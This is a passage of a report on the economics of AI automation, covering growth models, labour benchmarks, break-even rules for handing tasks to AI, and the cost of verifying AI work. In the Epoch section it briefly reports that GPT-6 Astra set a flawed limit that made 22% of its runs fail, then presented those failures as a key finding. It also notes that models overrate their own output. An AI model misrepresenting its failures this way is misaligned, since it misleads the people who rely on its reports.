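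Φ = (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

where the rates are those at the start of the simulation. For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. For the computer sector, with an automation rate of 4%, it is about 2. The full model gives 0.95 and 2.06.

Even at Φ = 2.06, the explosion takes decades. The paper's simplified formula puts it 23 years away, and the full simulation puts it about 40 years away, because people still have to do a shrinking set of essential tasks in the meantime.

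### Is the past a guide to AI?

Dominic Coey's critique appeared on 11 March 2026, when only the January draft and its slow simulation were available. Coey accepts the paper as a measure of past automation. But little in the model is specific to AI, and a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. For example, it has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up further AI research.

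Coey also doubts that research will stay as difficult as it has been. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, and choose better experiments. The model is very sensitive to the difficulty of research. If raising the stock of ideas by 1% took a 2% increase in research spending instead of 3%, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti test a milder change, a one-time 25% increase in research productivity. They find that income is 22% above trend twenty years later, compared with 4% without the increase.

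Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose number grows with investment in AI. In a task model, a digital worker is a kind of machine. Adding digital workers changes the forecast only if they can do tasks that other machines can't, or if investment multiplies them much faster than ordinary capital. The first condition is another way of assuming faster automation.

Coey points out that machines may also help with the tasks people still do. This fits the historical estimates less well, because such help should have appeared as human improvement, and the accounting shows hardly any. But that result depends on the same ChatGPT estimates.

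In July, after the fast simulation had appeared, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor considered even that too slow. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the simulation, and argues that AI broke with the historical pattern about a decade ago, when developers moved from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from that change.

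That is a fair criticism of the data, but it doesn't establish how fast automation will now go. To estimate that, Bayesian Investor takes a trend from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which AI completes ever longer tasks, and extends it to physical work. The extension is a guess, because METR's tests consist mostly of software tasks. The blogger defends it, and a forecast of general-purpose robots around 2030, by arguing that robots already have software that can learn and now mainly need more computing power, more data and ordinary hardware engineering. The blogger takes the slow simulation to imply that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later.

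Jones and Tonetti don't cite Coey's critique in their March draft, which is dated 18 days after it, but the fast simulation they added answers part of it. They regard the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of both. Their model still has a single stock of ideas and the same assumptions about how hard research is, so it doesn't answer the objection about AI improving itself.

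More broadly, Jones argues that technologies take longer to spread than their promoters expect. He points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. Even so, he writes in his February slides that he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He has since co-written *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which includes an "extreme" scenario for the years to 2030.

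### Which assumption moves the date most?

Bayesian Investor says that the slow growth in the paper comes almost entirely from the elasticity of substitution, and hardly at all from the automation rate. The formula for Φ suggests otherwise. It gives these values:

| Automation rate | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (private business) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% a year (computers) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

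Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 at the historical automation rate adds about 0.4 to Φ. Raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4% adds at least 0.9 at any σ in the table. At 4%, Φ would be 1.5 even if σ were zero, and growth would still explode. This approximation is rough because it holds the starting growth rate fixed, but the full simulations show the same pattern. Switching to the computer sector's pace changes income in 2060 from 13% above trend to infinite, a far bigger difference than the one between the two drafts.

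The date therefore depends mostly on how quickly machines take over the tasks people still do, and the critics are right to concentrate on that. Their expectations require a very sharp break with the past. By the ChatGPT estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%. At the computer sector's rate of 4%, it would take about 75 years. To reach 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year.

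## How much of today's work AI systems can do

Machines can take over the remaining tasks that quickly only if AI can do many of them now or will be able to soon. Researchers measure this by giving AI models samples of paid work. The best models pass less than a sixth of the samples on one test and about 70% on another. The results differ mostly because the tests include different work and use different standards for passing.

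### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025). Researchers recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each sample contains the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. The projects include jewellery designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

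An AI agent is a model that works through a job on its own and can use other software. The agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human graders then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, which covers only the 218 projects that the testers could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranks no model newer than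 these, so the best systems of December 2026 can probably do more.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The agents of 2025 could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. Fable 5 also had more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The $150 budget is close to the $200 that the median project cost, so an agent that passes the test may not be much cheaper than a freelancer.

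Scale Labs reports that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but the pass rate of 2.5% makes this weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Still, human graders are much better than AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate matched the human one for older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's AI agents are still weak at using 3D software.

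### Professional documents

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks from their own work, which take an expert seven hours on average.

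For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's. The work was unlabeled, although the experts could sometimes guess from the style which came from a model. They rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's.

That result is from 2025 and is weak evidence about today's models. OpenAI reported no GDPval result when it released GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

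The 47.6% on GDPval and the 2.5% on the RLI both date from autumn 2025, and both measure how often the AI's work was at least as good as a professional's. Most of the gap must therefore come from the choice of tasks. GDPval contains many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the RLI has much more design, video and 3D work.

RLI projects are also longer, but this may matter less than expected, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. They can do some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, and finish it in minutes.

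### Written tasks across the economy

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech tested many more kinds of work, but in much smaller pieces. They started with the 18,786 tasks in the O*NET database and kept the 62.6% for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of these tasks that contained all the necessary information, and 41 models answered them in at most 700 words.

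The graders had at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know that AI had written the answers. They judged how a manager would see each one. Results so far cover 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings:

- 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient without any edits
- 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's
- 27% were better than an average worker's.

These averages include weak and old models. The best models of mid-2025 gave a minimally sufficient answer to more than 70% of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The newest model in the study came out in August 2025, so even the best models it tested are now old.

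Legal work had the lowest pass rate, 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69.0%. The study tested only what a model can do in writing, which is a small part of a repair technician's job, so these rates don't mean that AI is better at repair work than at legal work.

As on the RLI, task length made little difference. A model that passes 60% of tasks of a given length passes about 53% of tasks that take ten times as long, compared with about 34% on METR's software-heavy tests. Outside software, task length therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether AI can do a task, which counts against Bayesian Investor's extension of METR's trend to other kinds of work.

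Pass rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year for both short and long tasks. If that continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to pass 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030 at the lowest standard, and 85% to 96% at the standard of an average worker. They call these forecasts an upper bound because computing power may become harder to scale. Scores on the RLI show little sign of a slowdown so far, with the best score rising by 13 points in under eight months.

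### A research group tests its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to automate its own staff's work. Its test has 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context and choose the right tools. Epoch graded the results by hand against the requirements it sets for employees, and would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

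*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks. Two Claude models did meet the contractor standard when analysing a data centre.

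An average of 65% doesn't mean that AI did 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the October results, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

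The finding that no model passed any task makes AI look somewhat less capable than it is. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. If testers drop every task AI can do, models will fail all the tasks that remain. One research group's work is also a very small sample of the economy.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Graders | Standard for a pass | Best result | Newest models tested |
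|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | Trained evaluators | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 mainly digital occupations | Other experts in the occupation | At least as good as the expert's work | 47.6% | Models of 2025 |
| MIT FutureTech | Written tasks based on O*NET | Workers with experience in the occupation | Usable without edits | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks | Models up to August 2025 |
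| Epoch AI | Epoch's own work | Epoch | Meets every requirement for staff | No task passed | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

### Why AI does better at mathematics

The same generation of models gets nearly everything right on problems that most professionals couldn't attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), it got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, similar to many tasks on GDPval and the RLI. So the difficulty and length of the work explain little of the gap.

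A physics problem of this kind states everything a solver needs and has one right answer, whereas someone designing a chart for Epoch has to work out what readers need to see. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Models also did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left some of the context out of GDPval's instructions.

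Training probably widens the gap. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward it for correct answers. There is no equally easy way to check a floor plan or an advertisement, and AI judges aren't yet reliable enough to do it. The RLI's judge gave scores that were far too high, and Hong found that models rated their own output above better work by people. If this explanation is right, AI will keep improving fastest at work that developers can check easily.

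Most work also has to meet many requirements at once, and a client may reject it for missing one. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the 91 tasks in a test. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

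An AI system's ability varies even across technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Neither a mathematics score nor a general index can therefore substitute for measuring the range of tasks a system can do.

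### What the tests leave out

None of the four tests includes physical work. Driverless cars and robots already do some of it, but measuring them takes different tests.

The tests also leave out much digital work because it is hard to grade. Mazeika and colleagues excluded search engine optimisation, because a client has to wait to see whether it succeeded, and work that involves dealing with people, such as tutoring. GDPval has no tasks that depend on personal data, a company's own software, conversations or extensive unwritten knowledge.

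Few of the pharmacist's nine duties would qualify under GDPval's rules without changes. Giving vaccinations is physical work. Explaining medicines, supervising technicians and resolving bills with insurers all involve talking to people, and patient records contain personal data. A test could include checking for drug interactions, but only with an invented patient.

The RLI leaves out back-end programming, which is work on the parts of software that users don't see, because graders couldn't easily assess it on their web-based platform. Including it would probably have raised AI models' scores, since they are relatively good at programming.

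The benchmarks also leave out long-term responsibilities. A freelancer's project ends on delivery, but an employee may look after the same client or system for years, and has to notice when something needs doing. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to come with greater usefulness in practice. But the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over a digital profession from start to finish.

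ORGWorld, a newer benchmark, comes closer by simulating nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the other models stayed below 20%. The leader's result is impressive, but a day is much shorter than a year of running a department. A simulated day also doesn't show how quickly AI would learn a new task.

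### Why a test score is not a share of the economy

In the MIT study, 62.6% of tasks passed the first screening and models passed 60% of the tests. Multiplying the two gives 38%, but that figure weights every task in O*NET equally. Task breadth weights tasks by their cost, so 38% can't be read as the share of American work that AI can do.

The RLI's prices show how much the weights can matter. Half of its 240 projects cost $200 or less, so the cheapest 120 cost at most $24,000 of the set's total of about $144,000. An agent that could do only those 120 would have an automation rate of 50% but would do at most 17% of the work by value.

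The 38% also includes many tasks that AI can only partly do. A task passed the MIT screening if a language model might save a tenth of the time, and the models then had to handle only a written example of the task. For example, a model could write perfect instructions for giving a vaccination, but someone would still have to give it.

An average pass rate also doesn't show how reliable AI is at any one task. A rate of 60% could mean that AI always succeeds at 60% of tasks and never at the rest, or that it succeeds six times out of ten at every task. In the first case, a firm could hand the 60% over to AI entirely, but in the second, a person would have to check all of its work, which could cost more than AI saves.

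Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built the *GDPx* benchmark from fields where they think the most capable AI will be worth the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and deliberately left out government, property and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their approach is sensible for comparing expensive models, but the 12% is nearly useless as an estimate of task breadth because the sample leaves out ordinary work.

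Even if tasks were weighted perfectly, the share AI can do wouldn't equal the share of jobs it can do, because workers can shift their time to other tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and spends the time on clients' aims and strategy instead.

### How much firms and workers use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

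The Census and Gallup figures are compatible. The Census Bureau counts businesses, most of which are small, while Gallup counts people, who may use AI without any decision by their employer. Gallup's figure also includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

Companies' profits have changed less than their use of AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown.

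Experienced workers in the MIT study judged more than half of the AI answers usable without edits, yet about five in six employees don't use AI daily. Many of those employees do physical work. For the others, AI is harder to use than it was in the study, where each prompt already contained all the information the model needed. Mertens and colleagues note that supplying this information at work can be difficult or expensive, and that regulation sometimes prevents it. AI could therefore do more than its current use suggests if someone prepared the work for it, but in most offices today it can't do as much as the test scores suggest.

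Most surveys of AI use also don't show whether it has replaced anyone at a task. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* comes closer, reporting that one in five US workers said in 2026 that AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. The figure doesn't show how much work this was, so a worker who gave AI one small job would count as much as one who had stopped hiring contractors.

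OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, the source of the RLI's projects. It also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients were therefore paying people for more work on these projects even as agents were becoming able to do some freelance jobs alone.

Hong and colleagues think AI's effect on the economy has lagged behind its test scores because work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix each mistake. They expect the effect to grow as AI meets all the requirements on more tasks. This has happened with basic charts at Epoch, which now partly automates them in its daily work.

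## How good AI must be before a task is handed over

Epoch AI would hand a task to AI only if a model met every requirement Epoch sets for its staff. Few firms need to be that strict about everything they do, because the error rate they can accept differs from task to task. A higher rate is acceptable in draft newsletters, where a mistake takes a few minutes to fix, than in prescriptions, where a mistake can kill someone.

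### The break-even rule

A firm that wants to keep its costs down hands a task to AI when

running cost + checking cost + AI's error rate × loss per error < wage cost + person's error rate × loss per error

AI's error rate here includes only the mistakes that remain after checking. Solving for it gives the highest rate the firm can accept:

person's error rate + (wage cost − running cost − checking cost) / loss per error

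Suppose a pharmacist spends most of an hour reviewing all the medicines a patient takes. The review costs $60 in wages, and the pharmacist makes a mistake in 2% of reviews. AI can do the review for $2 and checking its work costs another $15, so the pharmacy saves $43 per review before counting mistakes. If each mistake costs $1,000, AI can make mistakes in up to 6.3% of reviews before it becomes more expensive than the pharmacist. If each mistake costs $10,000, the limit is about 2.4%.

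Wages matter too. The table compares the pharmacist with a worker who makes just as many mistakes but costs only $20 per review.

| Loss per mistake | Highest acceptable error rate, replacing the $60 worker | Highest acceptable error rate, replacing the $20 worker |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 45% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| $10,000 | 2.4% | 2.03% |
| $100,000 | 2.04% | 2.003% |

The more a mistake costs, the closer AI's error rate has to be to the person's. AI also has to be more accurate to replace a lower-paid worker than a higher-paid one, because the savings are smaller. If checking cost $70 instead of $15, AI would cost $12 more than the pharmacist and would have to make fewer mistakes. If each mistake cost $1,000, its error rate could be at most 0.8%.

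No single "human-level" threshold applies to every task. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure whether AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, which is too high a standard for some tasks and too low for others.

A firm can use much less reliable AI if it checks the AI's work. Suppose the check catches 80% of mistakes and the pharmacist redoes those reviews. The firm could then accept an AI that gets almost 24% of reviews wrong before checking if a mistake costs $1,000, or 11% if it costs $10,000. At $10,000 per mistake, a $15 check pays for itself if it catches one mistake in about 650 reviews.

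The rule assumes that AI's mistakes are no worse on average than a person's. It also applies to one task at a time, although errors can build up over a job with many steps.

### When sharing a task is cheapest

A firm can often pay for more accuracy, so it also has to decide how much to buy. Computer vision is the best-studied case. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that can leave a visual task to people, automate it fully or automate it partly. Partial automation here means that AI and a person share a single task. The firm's cost is

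wage cost × (1 − v × r) + cost of the AI system

- v is the share of the task's working time that is visual. People still do the rest.
- r is the share of the visual work that the AI saves. It rises with the AI's accuracy, and at 100% the visual part is fully automated.

To estimate r, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty about the right answer the AI removes. Suppose a pharmacist finds a loose tablet that could equally well be any of 16 medicines. Identifying it takes four yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list. If software narrows the list to two, it has done the work of three questions, so r is 75%. (The model actually stops a little short of certainty, at the error rate that is usual for workers.)

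This model assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Li and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which people's reaction times rose in a straight line with uncertainty, and later studies of reading and simple decisions. These are weak evidence for work that takes minutes or hours. The model also leaves out the time needed to check the AI's part, so the pharmacist trusts that the tablet is one of the two. Yet Li and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which seeing an AI's predictions did not always make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. The model may therefore underestimate how long a shared task takes.

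To estimate the cost of accuracy, they fine-tuned a vision model, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. They tried 80 combinations of task difficulty, amount of data and model size, then fitted a formula to the results. For a task with two possible answers, the formula implies that a small system saves 80% of the visual work and a larger one 91%. The larger system needs four times as much data and about 100 times as much computation for training. A firm might reasonably decide that the extra 11 percentage points aren't worth paying for, and have a person do the remaining fifth of the work. With 500 possible answers, the same upgrade raises the saving from 35% to 75%, so it is much more likely to be worthwhile.

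Li and colleagues then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy. They surveyed 3,778 people who knew the occupations and asked them, among other things, how often workers make mistakes on each task. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task requires and how many answers are possible, and five researchers reviewed its estimates. The table shows how much visual work, measured by pay, would be automated if costs were kept as low as possible.

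| Who shares an AI system | Through partial automation | Through full automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers within one firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Workers across the whole economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% |

The whole-economy total is still less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome even in the long run. The first row of the table supports this, but the second contradicts it. Paying for the last few points of accuracy is nearly always worthwhile once enough users share the cost of a system. Sharing within a single industry group is enough to bring the total to 96.7%. Where an industry group does choose partial automation, AI takes over 93% of the visual work on average.

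Difficult tasks are the exception. Airport security screeners mostly choose between a few possible answers. In the model, AI automates 24% of their working time at the industry level, almost all of it fully. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks such as identifying species, with about 250 possible answers. AI automates less than half of that time, and none of it fully.

The firm-level total of 10.8% is uncertain. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), the study behind Brookings' bakery example, estimated 23% for nearly the same tasks, although it considered only full automation. Giving firms the option of partial automation can't make automation less attractive, so the lower figure must come from different data and cost estimates.

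### Why large firms automate first

Sharing matters so much because a large part of the cost comes before the AI does any work. Someone has to collect data, train or adapt the system and connect it to the firm's software. If the AI makes as many mistakes as the person, the number of tasks needed to recover this cost is

fixed cost / (wage cost − running cost − checking cost)

If setting up the AI for medicine reviews costs $100,000 and each review saves $43, the pharmacy needs about 2,300 reviews to break even. That would take almost five years for a shop that does 500 reviews a year, but less than three weeks for a chain that does 50,000.

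Brookings calls the break-even size the "minimum viable scale". At the now-outdated costs its researchers assumed, a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. Even a firm with more than a million workers would have left the last 15% to people. Savings vary so widely between tasks that the cost of AI has to fall many times over before a moderate number of additional tasks become worth automating.

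Large firms also led earlier waves of automation. In *Not a Typical Firm*, Hubmer and Restrepo (2021) observe that the US labour share has fallen while the labour share of a typical firm has risen. Fixed costs can explain both trends. If only the largest firms can justify the fixed cost of automating, they can lower the national labour share while most firms change little.

Lashkari, Li and colleagues, in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation* (October 2026), build a fixed cost for each task into a model of the whole economy. They estimate the costs of training and running vision systems from a fine-tuning experiment, match the model to US data for 2023, and assume the price of computing keeps falling at its recent pace. In the model, 23% of firms, employing 60% of all workers, use computer vision to automate work by 2035. These firms have about five times as many employees on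 average as other firms.

In one model, differences in scale explain about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage over people from one task to another. So if two tasks are equally hard for AI, firms may automate one decades before the other because many more workers do it.

*AI and Scale*, an earlier draft from March 2026, has the same adoption figures but puts the contribution of scale at about three quarters. It projects that computer vision will raise output by only about 7% by 2075, with real wages rising throughout. In both versions, the labour share falls and then recovers because the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI drops from above 1 to below 1. As AI gets cheaper, its share of spending therefore grows at first and later shrinks.

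### Do general-purpose models remove the fixed costs?

General-purpose models remove much of the cost of training. The developer pays for it once and charges every customer by use, so a corner pharmacy gets the same model as a national chain. This resembles the second row of the table above, where firms automate almost everything. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that in their setting a very large model would fully automate tasks of ordinary difficulty. The largest model they tested had 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than today's leading systems.

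Survey data fit the idea that trying AI on a new task now takes little effort. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in over 80% of occupations, and for over 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of workers use AI. It couldn't have spread to so many tasks if each had needed its own model. But the share of workers using it reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks. A worker can ask a chatbot for help without the firm setting anything up, but handing over the whole task takes more preparation.

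That preparation includes testing. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 2.4%, a pharmacy would need about 125 test reviews without a mistake, and many more if the AI made a few. For the shop with 500 reviews a year, that is three months of reviews, and it might have to start again when the supplier replaced the model. A supplier could run the tests for all its customers, but only if their patients and records were similar enough for the results to apply to them all.

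The Brookings article argued that firms would still have to customise ready-made models. That now looks too pessimistic about training but roughly right about connecting a model to a firm's records and testing it there. The 2035 forecast for computer vision is therefore a poor guide to office work done with language models. About a quarter of US businesses already use some kind of AI, a share that Lashkari and colleagues don't expect computer vision alone to reach by 2035.

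### When checking becomes the limit

In the pharmacy example, running the AI costs $2 and checking its work costs $15. Even free AI would save only another $2 per review, so any large further saving has to come from cheaper checking or fewer mistakes.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to happen across the economy. They argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making it cheaper to do tasks, while checking depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly. A task is safe to automate only if AI costs less than a person's wage and checking costs no more than the firm is willing to pay. This gives four groups of tasks:

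| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | AI does the task safely | Firms are tempted to use AI unchecked |
| AI is more expensive than a person | People do the task | People do the task, relying on judgement |

As AI gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. They move from right to left only if checking also gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the top right group to grow, along with the amount of work that looks finished but nobody has verified.

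Their formula for the cost of checking is

checker's wage × time until the outcome is known / checker's experience

A compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run, reports an error within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to fail. More experienced checkers can judge the likely outcome sooner, but they may charge so much more that checking is no cheaper.

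Experience could also become scarcer, because people gain it by doing the routine work that AI takes over. In the model, if routine work halves and nothing replaces it as training, experience eventually halves too, which doubles the cost of checking at a given wage. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence of fewer junior jobs in these occupations, but it is too early to know whether there will be fewer competent checkers in twenty years. Simulated practice, which Catalini and colleagues recommend, might replace some of the lost training.

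The argument is theoretical, and its weakest part is the role of time. Taken literally, the formula makes advice 365 times as expensive to check if its results appear after a year rather than the next day, even if reading it takes ten minutes either way. Catalini and colleagues reply that the firm pays the checker to be responsible for the outcome, not just to read. But someone also has to bear that responsibility when a person does the work. Investors, for example, hire fund managers without knowing for years whether the managers' choices were good. The break-even rule also requires no check if AI's unchecked error rate is low enough.

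A firm instead needs good evidence of that error rate, which is harder to get for AI than for an experienced employee. Suppliers replace models often, and a model used by thousands of firms can make the same mistake in all of them at once. Having a second AI check the work is of limited help because, as Catalini and colleagues point out, the two may share blind spots. The AI judge built for the Remote Labor Index passed almost three times as many projects as human graders did, which suggests that this worry is justified.

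### Work that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs show how much difference easy checking makes. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean against the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof, and there is no need to wait to see whether the proof holds up.

Under these conditions, AI can be worth using even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose an attempt at a proof costs $2, checking it is almost free, and a person would charge $60 for the same proof. The firm can discard failed attempts and try again, so AI is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than once in 30 attempts on average. It can fail 96% of the time and still be worth using, compared with 6.3% or 2.4% for the medicine reviews.

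For such work, Catalini and colleagues' claim that checking will become the limit is wrong if "checking" has its ordinary meaning. They avoid this problem by calling proofs a case of "easy verification" and by counting any check a computer can do, such as a software test, as part of doing the task. "Verification" then means only the checks that still need people, so the claim that people limit it is partly true by definition. The substantive question is how much of the economy's work will keep needing such checks.

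Even in mathematics, formal checking still requires people. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down, but a mathematician has to check that the statement is what they meant. This is usually manageable because a theorem can be a few lines long even if its proof runs to thousands. An exact description of everything a program should and shouldn't do can be long and easy to get wrong, so software firms use tests to catch some faults and have people review the code for the rest.

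Most work has no formal standard of correctness, and quick feedback isn't always a good substitute for one. An insurer's computer can accept a pharmacy's claim within seconds even if the claim is for the wrong medicine. An AI that learned only from accepted claims could become very good at getting claims accepted while still billing for the wrong things. Catalini and colleagues rightly warn that such measures of success become less reliable once AI optimises for them. In a pharmacy, AI can probably take over checks against a database of drug interactions long before a firm can cheaply verify the AI's advice to a patient with several illnesses.

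### Whose losses count

A firm may hand over a task too early if other people bear part of the loss. Suppose a mistake in a medicine review does $10,000 of harm, but the pharmacy pays only $1,000 of it and the patient bears the rest. The pharmacy will accept an AI error rate of up to 6.3%, but would accept only about 2.4% if it had to pay for all the harm. Between those two rates, the pharmacy saves money by using AI, but its patients lose more than it saves.

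Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers where regulators are strict or the firm must pay for its failures, as in health care, finance and defence. They expect firms to skip expensive checks where harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak. They propose stricter liability and insurance to make firms pay more of the cost of their mistakes. In the pharmacy, full liability would lower the acceptable error rate from 6.3% to 2.4% and delay the handover until AI, or the checking of its work, improved enough.

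## When one task depends on the next

An AI that gets 99% of medicine reviews right may be good enough for a pharmacy, because each review stands on its own. Most products take many steps, though, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If a job has 100 steps and AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting them all right.

| Success rate per step | Chance of no mistake in 10 steps | Chance of no mistake in 100 steps |
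|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to a benchmark score, but it would more than double the share of 100-step jobs completed correctly.

The calculation assumes that every step is essential, that nobody corrects mistakes, and that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another.

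### Checks, retries and shared causes

Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of mistakes and AI corrects those. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing all 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 82%.

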